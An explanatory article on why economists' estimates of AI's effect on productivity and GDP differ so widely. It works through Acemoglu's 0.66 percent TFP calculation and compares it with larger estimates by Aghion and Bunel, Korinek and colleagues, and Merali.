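# Modest macroeconomic estimates of AI and the acceleration of research they leave out

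## What growth forecasts measure and where research enters

Forecasts of the economic effect of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much more an economy will produce with AI than without it. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Tom Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen from 2023 to 2025. Many multiply the share of existing work that AI will affect by the cost AI saves there, and usually arrive at a single-digit percentage gain over ten years. Critics object that this leaves out what AI might do for research, the source of new technology. Some models that include research give growth rates no large economy has ever had.

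### Output, inputs and tasks

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final products avoids counting the flour in a loaf of bread twice. GDP largely omits what people do for themselves at home, so an evening's help from a chatbot hardly affects it. The usual forecasts for US GDP growth, with no special allowance for AI, are about 2.0 percent a year over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run. Those baselines appear in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each of the five groups expected growth of 2.5 percent.

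GDP can grow simply because more people work or firms install more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that remains after subtracting both, and economists use it as their main measure of technical progress. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it in an annual release, *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), by dividing an index of output by a combined index of labour and capital. In private business outside farming, labour input grew by 1.1 percent in 2025 and capital input by 2.7 percent. The Bureau weights each by its share of costs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses the conventional US value of 60 percent for the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. That leaves 40 percent for the owners of capital. With these round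 weights, combined inputs grew by 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 2.7, or about 1.7 percent, which matches the Bureau's own figure. Output grew by 2.6 percent, which leaves just under one percent for TFP. The Bureau, working from unrounded data, puts TFP growth at 0.8 percent, compared with an average of 0.9 percent a year from 1987 to 2025.

Because TFP is a remainder, it reflects more than technology. Economies of scale raise it, as does the movement of workers and capital from less to more productive firms. A discovery does not raise TFP until somebody uses it in production.

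Most economists who study automation divide work into tasks that a person or a machine can do, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. A job includes many tasks, and AI may take over a lawyer's contract reviews but not the court appearances. Korinek and colleagues count each performance of a task separately, since a firm may give some contracts to AI and others to its staff. They weight each task by its share of all wages, so tasks on which employers spend more count for more.

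### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect raises output by a fixed percentage, while a growth effect makes output rise faster year after year. The two can look alike over a short period, but over a long one the growth effect becomes much larger because it compounds.

The figures below assume that TFP would grow by 1 percent a year without AI, roughly its recent American pace. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add no more than 0.66 percent to TFP over ten years. The first scenario treats that 0.66 percent as a one-time gain, complete by year ten and permanent afterwards. In the second, AI raises TFP growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. TFP starts at 100 in both.

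| | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: growth of 1 percent a year | 110.5 | 134.8 |
| One-time gain of 0.66 percent | 111.2 | 135.7 |
| Growth of 2 percent a year | 121.9 | 181.1 |

After ten years, the faster-growing economy is 10.4 percent above the path without AI, about sixteen times the one-time gain of 0.66 percent. After thirty years, it is 34 percent above that path, while the economy with the one-time gain is still 0.66 percent above it.

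A level effect raises the growth rate while it is arriving. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, spread over a decade, comes to about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, and forecasters often quote their results in that form. A reader cannot tell from the annual figure alone whether growth will stay higher after the decade ends. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek separated level effects from lasting growth effects in a 2023 essay that Cunningham summarises. In their "Level" projection, AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive, and because such work accounts for about 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent. Their "Level+Growth" projection adds one percentage point to annual growth, assuming that more productive thinkers also innovate faster. Output then nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a rise of a third in their baseline.

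More research does not guarantee a growth effect in the strict sense, however. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, a one-time rise in research speeds up growth only for a while, leaving output higher than it would have been but growing no faster than before. Economists call models with this property semi-endogenous. In one of the latest, *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), a society's research effort mainly determines the long-run level of technology, while population growth determines its long-run growth rate. On this view, the outcome in the bottom row of the table requires research effort to keep growing faster than before, decade after decade, rather than jump once. The level effect of a single jump could still be large, and it could take decades to arrive, which makes it hard to distinguish from a growth effect within the ten years that most forecasts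 cover.

### Three ways AI can raise output

AI can make existing tasks cheaper. If a lawyer reviews more contracts in a day with an AI assistant, or the software reviews them by itself, each review costs less and the economy can use the saved resources elsewhere. The result is a level effect. Once the cost of a review has fallen by a third, the saving recurs every year, but it grows only if the software improves again or spreads to more tasks.

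AI can also lead firms to install more capital per worker. When machines and software can do more, investing in them is more profitable, so firms build data centres and buy equipment until the return on further investment falls back. This extra capital raises GDP and wages but not TFP, which is what remains after subtracting the contribution of capital. Forecasts of GDP and TFP can therefore differ widely even when they describe the same future. In the mildest of the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues work out for 2030, AI raises TFP by 0.7 percent and the capital stock by 2.3 percent. Capital earns 40 percent of income, so GDP rises by about 0.7 + 0.4 × 2.3, or 1.6 percent, more than twice the gain in TFP. In their most extreme scenario, TFP is 13 percent higher and GDP is 32 percent higher. Anyone comparing Acemoglu's TFP figure with another forecaster's GDP figure has to account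 for the extra capital before treating the difference as a disagreement about AI.

Finally, AI can speed up the discovery of new ideas. Chemists who use it may find a better battery material years earlier than they otherwise would have, which benefits every firm that makes or uses batteries. The same software also saves the chemists time on their reports, but that only lowers the cost of an existing task. The value of the earlier battery is additional and may be many times greater. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has cut work on some structural biology problems from months to hours. The commentary also explains why larger hopes rest on this channel than on the other two. The number of researchers has so far depended on the number of people, but if AI systems could read the literature,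 form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results, the research workforce could grow as fast as the supply of computing power.

### Research and the ideas it produces

The OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material*, which accompanies the manual that national statisticians follow, defines research and experimental development (R&D) as creative and systematic work done to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. The definition covers much more than university science. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) attributes $138 billion of that total to basic research, $174 billion to applied research, and $625 billion, or two thirds, to experimental development, in which firms turn what they already know into new or better products and processes. The National Science Board's *The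 State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) reports that businesses performed 77 percent of American R&D in 2024 and funded 75 percent.

Research spending was about 3.5 percent of US GDP in 2024, according to the national accounts figure that Korinek and colleagues use. The National Science Board puts the share at 3.4 percent, using surveys of the organisations that do the research. The share was 1.33 percent in 1953, as Gowder reports for the research-policy organisation SSTI, and most of the increase came before 1965. Research is therefore a small part of the economy by spending, smaller than many of the industries that depend on its results.

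Spending is a poor guide to what research is worth, because many people can use the same idea at once. A hundred bakeries need a hundred ovens, but they can all use the same improved recipe, and the recipe does not wear out. Economists call such goods nonrival, and they include drug formulas, chip designs and methods for scheduling deliveries. The benefit of an idea depends on how many people can use it and for how long, and only loosely on what it cost to find. US GDP was about 29 trillion dollars in 2024, so an idea that raised productivity by a tenth of one percent throughout the economy would add about 29 billion dollars a year, whether it had cost a million dollars to find or ten billion.

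Discoveries also add to a stock of knowledge that people keep using, whereas most of what an economy produces in a year, such as restaurant meals and haircuts, is gone by the end of it. Economists use the term "spillover" for the part of a discovery's benefit that goes to people who paid nothing towards the research. Competitors copy a product, customers get it for less than it is worth to them, and other inventors build on it. Spillovers are large enough that the Bureau of Labor Statistics routinely estimates their contribution to TFP.

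Patents and trade secrets keep many ideas from general use for years, and firms must spend money to put an idea to work. New methods also displace old ones, which is why the Bureau writes down the value of past research as it ages. Even with these limits, the benefit of an idea can spread across the whole economy, whereas a dollar saved on reviewing contracts is worth only that dollar.

### The disagreement

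Acemoglu's estimate lies near the bottom of the published range. It has AI raising TFP by 0.66 percent in total after ten years, counting only the gains from cheaper tasks and not any change in how science is done. Near the top is *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines the computing power behind AI, the automation of tasks and growth through new ideas. Cunningham notes that on its default settings, world output grows by 30 percent a year by 2035, fast enough to double in less than three years. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not expect average growth of that order in the United States over the next ten years. The two figures differ for reasons besides research. GATE also has AI taking over most tasks within two decades, with investment in computing that may exceed a tenth of world GDP, and AI Frontiers lists the range of tasks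 AI can do and the willingness of institutions to let it do them as separate disagreements. Including research in a model also does not guarantee a high forecast. Korinek and colleagues include it, and even in their scenario where GDP grows by 15 percent a year in 2030, faster discovery has by then added well under one percent to labour productivity. They call this a likely lower bound, because their model omits some of the ways in which research and automation feed each other. Economists can therefore agree that AI will help researchers and still differ enormously over the effect on growth, because they may disagree about how much of research AI can do, how readily extra effort turns into new ideas, whether the slowest steps hold back the rest, or whether better AI goes on to produce better AI.

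## How Acemoglu's calculation reaches 0.66 percent

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimates that the tasks AI will affect within ten years make up 4.6 percent of US GDP, and that AI will cut their cost by an average of 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.66 percent. He builds both from other researchers' studies of which tasks AI can do, where using it is profitable and how much time it saves, and he justifies the multiplication with a model of the whole economy.

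### The task model

The economy in the model makes one final good, which stands for everything in GDP, by combining a large number of tasks. If y(z) is the quantity of task z, and the tasks run from 0 to N, total output Y is

Y = [ ∫₀ᴺ y(z)^((σ − 1)/σ) dz ]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The integral adds up the contributions of all the tasks. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, substitution is hard, so, for example, a company that is short of deliveries gains little from extra contract reviews. Acemoglu uses 0.5, an estimate by the economist Anders Humlum.

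In the model, labour and capital, which includes software, are perfect substitutes within each task, so the cheaper one does all of it. If a lawyer can review a contract for $60 and a program can do it equally well for $50, the firm uses the program. Acemoglu orders the tasks by people's advantage over machines, from smallest to largest. Capital does every task below a cut-off, and people do every task above it.

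AI can raise productivity in this economy through four channels. Automation moves the cut-off up, as software takes over tasks that people used to do, such as classifying documents. With task complementarity, people keep a task but AI makes them better at it. For example, a programmer might hand routine code to the software and become more skilled at the rest of the job. AI can also deepen existing automation by making machines better at tasks they already do, such as controlling inventories. Finally, it can create new tasks.

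Acemoglu counts only automation and task complementarity. He leaves out the deepening of automation because the tasks most open to AI are mostly different from those that robots and earlier software took over. He also leaves out new tasks, a larger omission because he accepts that they could add more to productivity than all the savings on old ones. For example, an electrician with reliable advice from an AI system could fix harder, unfamiliar faults. He omits these gains because he has no good way to measure them and thinks AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data. Finally, he excludes changes in how science is done, which he considers unlikely on a large scale within ten years.

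Some new tasks may do harm, which Acemoglu estimates in a separate calculation that he calls very speculative and leaves out of the 0.66 percent. He assumes that revenue from activities such as manipulative social media and cyberattacks, together with spending on defence against the attacks, amounts to 2 percent of GDP. To value the harm, he uses a study in which college students wanted an average of $53 to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month, but would have paid $19 to have everyone they knew leave. If the companies could collect the whole $53, each dollar of revenue would come with a loss of about 36 cents. GDP would then appear to rise by 2 percent while people became worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent.

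### From one task to the whole economy

The model lets Acemoglu use Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity of an efficient economy raises total output in proportion to that activity's share of GDP. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 of output a day, including $50 of contract reviews. If AI makes reviews 20 percent cheaper, the same reviews cost $40, and $10 worth of labour and equipment is free to produce something else. Output can rise by $10, or 1 percent, which is the 5 percent share times the 20 percent saving.

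The general derivation takes a few lines. In competitive markets, GDP equals the value of all tasks at their prices. With p for the price of a task and y for its quantity,

Y = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + p₃y₃ + …

Now let AI make people or machines slightly more productive at some of the tasks, while the total amounts of labour and capital stay the same. At the existing prices, output changes by

ΔY = p₁Δy₁ + p₂Δy₂ + p₃Δy₃ + …

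where Δ means "the change in". Dividing both sides by Y, and rewriting each Δy as a percentage of its own y, gives

ΔY/Y = (p₁y₁/Y)(Δy₁/y₁) + (p₂y₂/Y)(Δy₂/y₂) + …

The first bracket in each pair is a task's share of GDP, and the second is the productivity gain in that task. Because labour and capital have not changed, all of the extra output counts as TFP. Tasks that AI does not touch contribute nothing, so the sum reduces to the task formula:

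TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving on them

The second step is the delicate one because it ignores people's reactions. Once reviews are cheaper, firms will move some lawyers to other work, and many prices will shift. In an efficient economy, these adjustments hardly matter when the change is small. Competition leads firms to spread their spending until the last dollar adds the same value in every task, so moving a dollar between tasks gains almost nothing. Economists call the general version of this argument the envelope theorem.

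The formula therefore holds only if markets are competitive and production has constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs give twice the output. If a monopolist kept some product scarce and expensive, an extra dollar of resources would be worth more there than elsewhere. AI could then raise or lower output substantially just by shifting resources. The economy is also static. Acemoglu compares output with and without AI, and no process of investment or discovery links the two. He holds constant the general level of technology that applies to all tasks.

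The changes must also be small, because the derivation uses prices from before AI arrived. The resulting error in this estimate is small. If the affected tasks form a single block with an elasticity of 0.5 between it and the rest of the economy, and firms adjust fully to the lower cost, the exact gain is 0.69 percent instead of 0.66. The approximation would be much worse if AI made a large part of the economy almost free. For small changes, the formula does not depend on the elasticity or on whether a saving comes from replacing people or helping them. This makes it easier to use the available studies, most of which do not separate the two.

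### How much of the economy AI affects

To identify the tasks that AI could do or speed up, Acemoglu draws on *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere. They started from O*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest language model, judged whether access to such a model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. About 15 percent of tasks met that standard with the language model alone. Including software that developers could build on top of the model raised the share to between 47 and 56 percent. Eloundou and colleagues measured technical potential and did not predict when, or whether, employers would act on it.

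Acemoglu uses a finer score from the same project, also from GPT-4, which measures in steps of a quarter the fraction of a task's activities that AI could perform. He treats a task as exposed only if this fraction is above one half, which leaves 4,089 exposed tasks. He groups tasks into occupations and weights each occupation by its total pay between 2019 and 2022. Exposed tasks account for 20 percent of the national wage bill, and he takes this to be their share of GDP too.

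Using AI would save money on only some of these tasks. To estimate how many, Acemoglu uses a figure from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The researchers identified 420 tasks that consist largely of looking at things and asked people familiar with the work how accurate a system would have to be to replace workers on each task. They then estimated the cost of building and running such a system and compared it with the pay of the workers who do the task.

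The study's example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6 percent of a baker's time, so a camera system that did it perfectly would save about $14,000 a year. Under the study's standard assumptions, such a system costs $1.77 million to develop and $243,000 a year to maintain. Few firms have enough people doing the same visual task to justify that expense. Across American businesses outside farming, the vision tasks that would be cost-effective to automate account for 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks.

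Applying that fraction to all exposed tasks gives 0.23 × 20 percent, or 4.6 percent of GDP. This is the weakest step in the calculation. Vision tasks account for only 1.6 percent of pay in the businesses Svanberg and colleagues studied, and Acemoglu extends the result to a group of mostly language-based tasks about twelve times as large. He calls this step "not innocuous" and explains that he had no comparable estimate for other kinds of AI. Svanberg and colleagues expect the economics to be broadly similar for language, but they also point to differences that would make automation cheaper there. Language models transfer between settings more readily than vision models, and firms often have plenty of text to train them on.

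Acemoglu also uses the 23 percent as a forecast for ten years ahead, but it measures the share of vision wages for which automation would be profitable at the costs of the time, with each firm developing its own system. If a single system could serve every firm in the country, the share would be 88 percent. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that vendors could get near that soon, because firms are slow to change suppliers and reluctant to share data. Falling costs would raise the share too. If systems became 50 percent cheaper every year, automation would be profitable for half of vision wages by 2026, but if costs fell by 10 percent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

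Part of the same team has since lowered the firm-level figure. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to staff, which is often cheapest because the last few points of accuracy cost so much. They find that automation is cost-effective for about 11 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks when each firm acts alone, and for far more when firms share a system. Whether firms share a system therefore affects the estimate more than which study's firm-level figure is used.

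### How much AI saves on each task

The savings figures come from experiments that compared people working with and without AI. Acemoglu bases his main estimate on two of these experiments and uses a third as a check.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang recruited people from a range of white-collar occupations online and gave them writing tasks that resembled their normal work, such as press releases and brief reports, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Those given access to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) finished 40 percent faster on average than those without it, and their work scored 18 percent higher for quality.

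Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company's customer service agents as some gained access to an AI tool that suggested replies, which they could copy or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved customers' problems about 14 percent faster. The less skilled agents gained the most, while the top fifth gained nothing. Customers' ratings fell slightly, but that could have been chance. Of the three studies, only this one followed people in their actual jobs.

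The third experiment produced a much larger effect. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them, at random, access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer works. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and faster work earned more money, up to $160. Thirty-five people in each group completed the job. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8 percent less than the 161 minutes the others took. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly lie between 21 and 89 percent.

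Acemoglu leaves the Copilot experiment out of his main estimate because the task was narrow and well defined, and the software had trained on a lot of similar code. Later studies of programmers support that decision. In a randomised trial reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), developers at one company were about 21 percent faster when they used AI. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, every study that extended the Copilot experiment to a broader population found a smaller effect. The largest field experiment, covering three organisations, found an effect roughly half as large.

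Acemoglu averages 40 and 14 percent to get a 27 percent saving in labour costs on affected tasks. He counts only speed, not changes in quality. He also does not subtract the price of the AI, which makes the saving look larger than it is. But 27 percent is well below the potential reduction of at least half that Eloundou and colleagues required to rate a task as exposed. They expected savings in practice to fall short of their ratings, and the experiments suggest they were right, at least for the tools of that period. A saving of 50 percent would raise Acemoglu's result to about 1.2 percent.

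Labour is only part of the cost of a task, since workers also need computers, offices and equipment. Acemoglu uses industry accounts, giving more weight to industries with more exposed work, and finds that labour makes up 53.5 percent of the total. A 27 percent saving on labour therefore lowers the full cost of a task by 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent.

### The result and its variants

Putting the pieces together gives

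0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66 percent. The four factors simply multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. If using AI paid on every exposed task, for instance, the gain would be 2.9 percent.

Acemoglu tries two changes that raise the estimate. The first is to include the Copilot experiment, which raises the average labour saving to 36 percent and the full saving to 19.3 percent. TFP then rises by 0.89 percent. The second is to assume that AI systems become cheaper over the decade. He reads the computer vision study as implying that a fall of 10 percent a year would make automation worthwhile for up to 30 percent of exposed work, or about 6 percent of GDP. The gain would again be about 0.9 percent. He calls this rate of decline "quite aggressive" because cheaper computer chips reduce only part of the cost of a system, and firms also pay for data and programmers.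 It is, however, the slowest of the three rates that Svanberg and colleagues simulate. Acemoglu does not combine the two changes, but doing so would give a gain of about 1.2 percent.

Acemoglu's preferred estimate is lower than his main one because he doubts that the experiments represent all exposed work. The experiments tested what he calls easy-to-learn tasks, which have a reliable measure of success and a simple relationship between actions and results. Examples include boiling an egg and writing a standard piece of code, which either runs or does not. An AI system can learn these tasks from results and may discover better methods than people use.

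In a hard-to-learn task, success depends on many details of the situation and is often hard to observe. Acemoglu's example is diagnosing a persistent cough. Without a large record of correct diagnoses, an AI system has to learn from what doctors usually decide, so it will tend to perform about as well as an average doctor. "Hard" here means hard for an outsider to learn, so such a task can still be straightforward for an experienced person.

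Acemoglu and a research assistant divided the exposed tasks into easy and hard ones by classifying the verbs in the task descriptions, with "transcribe" and "compute" as easy and "diagnose" and "hire" as hard. They also sorted 500 tasks by hand and trained an algorithm to classify the rest. Easy tasks made up 72.6 percent of exposed work, weighted by pay. Some of the results are doubtful. For example, the algorithm gave a 67 percent probability that writing reports or academic papers about climate research is an easy task, and Acemoglu thinks this understates how hard it will remain for AI.

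No experiment had measured how much AI saves on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumes 7 percent of labour costs, half the effect in the customer service study. That equals 3.7 percent of total costs. Easy tasks make up 3.3 percent of GDP and hard ones 1.3 percent, so the combined gain in TFP is 0.53 percent. The total is not very sensitive to the 7 percent guess. With no saving on hard tasks, the gain would be 0.48 percent, and with the same saving as on easy tasks, it would return to 0.66 percent.

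| Case | Share of GDP affected | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Including the Copilot experiment | 4.6% | 19.3% | 0.89% |
| AI systems 10% cheaper each year | about 6% | 14.4% | about 0.9% |
| Separate savings for hard tasks | 3.3% easy, 1.3% hard | 14.4% easy, 3.7% hard | 0.53% |

Earlier commentary sometimes quotes 0.71 percent, the upper limit in the April 2024 draft of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. The later working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research has 0.66 percent. The version in *Economic Policy*, published online in October 2024 and in print in 2025, keeps that figure and the 0.53 percent for the case with hard tasks.

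### From TFP to GDP

How much more GDP rises than TFP depends on how much capital firms add. In the simplest case, Acemoglu assumes that the capital stock grows by the same percentage as output. Capital earns 43 percent of income in the private business sector, so each 1 percent of extra capital adds 0.43 percent to GDP. If g is the total percentage rise in GDP, then

g = 0.66 + 0.43 × g

which gives g = 0.66/0.57, or 1.16 percent. Starting from the lower TFP gain of 0.53 percent, the same calculation gives 0.93 percent.

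Investment could respond more strongly, as it did to earlier kinds of automation. When a machine takes over a task from a person, the firm needs capital where it previously needed little or none. Acemoglu estimates this effect with a larger model that he and Pascual Restrepo developed to study American wages since 1980. GDP then rises by 1.56 percent, or by 1.4 percent if he estimates the savings on hard tasks separately. He regards these figures as upper limits too, since they require all the new investment to take place within ten years without making capital more expensive.

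The additional investment raises GDP more than it makes people better off, because a society has to consume less of what it produces to build more data centres and machines. In Acemoglu's model, consumers gain no more than the 1.16 percent of the simple case, even if GDP goes up by 1.56 percent.

### Why Acemoglu regards the figure as an upper bound

Besides the hard tasks, Acemoglu gives two reasons for expecting less than 0.66 percent, one of which is slow adoption. Fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small and medium-sized firms do much of the exposed work. This evidence is badly out of date because it comes from three years before ChatGPT. Firms can also now use AI through a subscription, without the kind of investment the bakery would have needed.

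The other reason is that firms adopting a major technology have to retrain staff and change how they work, so productivity may stagnate or even fall before it improves. Economists call this a J-curve. One study that Acemoglu cites predicts that the flat part of the curve lasts at least twenty years for digital technologies, which would push much of the 14.4 percent saving beyond his ten-year horizon. He does not adjust his figures for either adoption or reorganisation.

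Benoît Cœuré of the French competition authority added a further reason when he discussed the paper at a conference in April 2024. A few large technology companies control much of the data, computing power and money that AI developers need. Cœuré (2024), in *“The simple macroeconomics of transformative AI” by Daron Acemoglu*, warned that they could use this control to shut out competitors and make it expensive for customers to switch, which would slow the spread of AI through the economy. He still called Acemoglu's approach conservative because it treats AI as incremental technological change, and he thought the gains could turn out larger than estimated.

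The term "upper bound" applies only to the two channels that Acemoglu counts, and only if AI saves no more on each task than it did in the early experiments. His reasons for a lower figure concern how quickly firms adopt AI and how well it handles difficult work, and neither sets a limit on what better systems could save or what new tasks could add. Acemoglu believes that generative AI could bring much bigger gains if the industry changed direction and built tools that give reliable information to workers such as nurses, teachers and electricians.

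## Larger estimates from the same formula

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own numbers into Acemoglu's formula in *AI and Growth* (2024), two months after the first draft of his paper appeared. They estimate that AI will raise TFP by about 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, which is ten times his estimate. Neither estimate counts any effect of AI on the discovery of new ideas, so the whole gap comes from different judgements about AI's effect on ordinary work.

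### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Aghion and Bunel calculate 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page where readers can try their own inputs, lists these four inputs beside Acemoglu's. They are 3.0, 2.17, 1.48 and 1.07 times his, and because the formula multiplies them, the result is about 10.3 times his.

Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the gap can be divided among the inputs. The natural logarithm of 10.3 is 2.33, and that of 3.0 is 1.10, so exposure accounts for 1.10/2.33, or 47 percent, of the gap.

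| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Exposed tasks on which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.17 | 33% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.48 | 17% |
| Labour's share of task costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |

The 60 percent exposure figure comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which rates AI against the abilities that jobs require. Studies that rate AI task by task, including the one Acemoglu uses, give just under 20 percent. Pizzinelli and colleagues did not weight their figure by GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that weighting would make little difference.

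Part of the difference in exposure comes from how Acemoglu read his source. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, uses the same ratings from Eloundou and colleagues and finds that 40 percent of GDP is exposed. The ratings put each task in one of five categories: AI could do none of it, up to half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all. To make comparisons easier, Eloundou and colleagues numbered the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu read these numbers as the fraction of each task that AI could do. He counted only tasks with a fraction above half, so he excluded the middle category and kept only tasks of which AI could do at least 90 percent. Arnon includes the middle category with a weight of 70 percent and gives the next category a weight of 95 percent instead of Acemoglu's 75.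 Together, the two changes double Acemoglu's result to 1.3 percent and close about 30 percent of the total gap.

Aghion and Bunel allow for falling costs when estimating how much exposed work AI could do profitably. They cite an estimate that computing was getting 22 percent cheaper each year, and conclude from the projections of Svanberg and colleagues that, at that rate, AI would be profitable for about half of exposed work within ten years. The 22 percent covers only the cost of computing, not the cost of data or engineers. On the other hand, Aghion and Bunel note that AI has recently improved faster at language than at vision.

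Their 40 percent saving is the average of 56, 40 and 25 percent. The 56 percent comes from the Copilot experiment that Acemoglu left out. The 25 percent is the gain that the customer service agents reached after a few months with their AI tool, where Acemoglu used 14 percent. Replacing the Copilot result with the 26 percent gain from a later study of software developers, which Arnon cites, lowers the average to 30 percent and the TFP gain to about 5 percent.

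Aghion and Bunel say they keep Acemoglu's labour share, and their 57 percent, combined with his other inputs, does give the 0.71 percent in his April draft. This last input differs only because he later revised the share to 53.5 percent.

Aghion and Bunel also give a range for each input except the labour share. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.07 percentage points a year, the same as Acemoglu's figure, and multiplying the highest gives 1.24.

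### Three sets of inputs for 2030

Korinek and colleagues replace the profitability share in the formula with a diffusion share, the fraction of instances of an affected task in which AI is actually used. This accounts for slow adoption as well as cost. Their three scenarios assume the following.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
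| Performances of those tasks that use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on each performance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

The formula expresses the savings as logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), which suit large changes better than plain percentages. With a labour share of 60 percent, the extreme scenario gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80, or 14.4 percent. The full model, which does not assume small changes, gives 13.4 percent.

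The modest scenario closely resembles Acemoglu's estimate. AI does 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent, of the economy's labour tasks, compared with his 4.6 percent, and saves about as much on each task. The main difference is that the gain arrives by 2030 instead of taking a decade.

In the simple formula, the extreme gain is twenty times the modest one. Diffusion accounts for 37 percent of that difference in logarithms, the saving for 33 percent and the range of affected tasks for 31 percent. Research contributes very little, yet GDP in the extreme scenario grows by 15 percent in the year to 2030. A forecaster can therefore predict such growth without expecting AI to transform science, because a large level effect that arrives within a few years can produce it too. A level effect could not sustain that growth, because in this model AI can eventually affect at most the 62 percent of labour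 tasks in cognitive occupations. Once AI does all of them, only further savings on the same tasks would add to output.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do in 2030, how much it would be used and how much it would speed up work. Entering the median answers into the formula gives a TFP gain of about 4.6 percent, though about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

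### Savings from newer models

The experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate used AI from 2023 or earlier. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested thirteen models of different sizes and ages. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract, with one of the models or with none. Participants earned a fixed $15 for each acceptable piece of work, so base pay per minute measures their speed. This pay rate was 81 percent higher with AI. People also finished about 8 percent faster for each year newer their model was.

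Merali projects this trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade, and gets a productivity gain of 175 percent on exposed tasks. The formula then gives 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20 percent over ten years.

This calculation has only three factors because it drops the profitability filter. Merali assumes that AI is profitable on every exposed task, since running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. That is plausible for a chatbot but leaves out the cost of reorganising work. The calculation also depends on firms adopting AI wherever it is profitable. Restoring the 23 percent filter would reduce the result to 4.6 percent.

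The calculation also uses a productivity gain of 175 percent where the formula needs a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 64 percent less time. Using 64 percent, still without the filter, gives a gain of about 7 percent. Solving the task model exactly, with an elasticity of 0.5, raises that to about 8.5 percent because the saving is too large for the simple approximation. With the filter restored, both methods give a gain below 2 percent. Most of the difference between Merali's result and Acemoglu's therefore comes from the missing filter and the change of units, not from better models.

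The experiment gives mixed evidence about newer models. Working alone on analytical tasks, the best models earned average grades above 6 out of 7, while people without AI averaged 3.5. But people who used AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, which suggests they often made the best models' work worse. On tasks that required several steps with other software, such as building a project chart and emailing it, the gain in speed was small enough to be due to chance. Participants had only a chat window, however, so this result is weak evidence about current systems that operate such software themselves.

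### Forecasts from institutions

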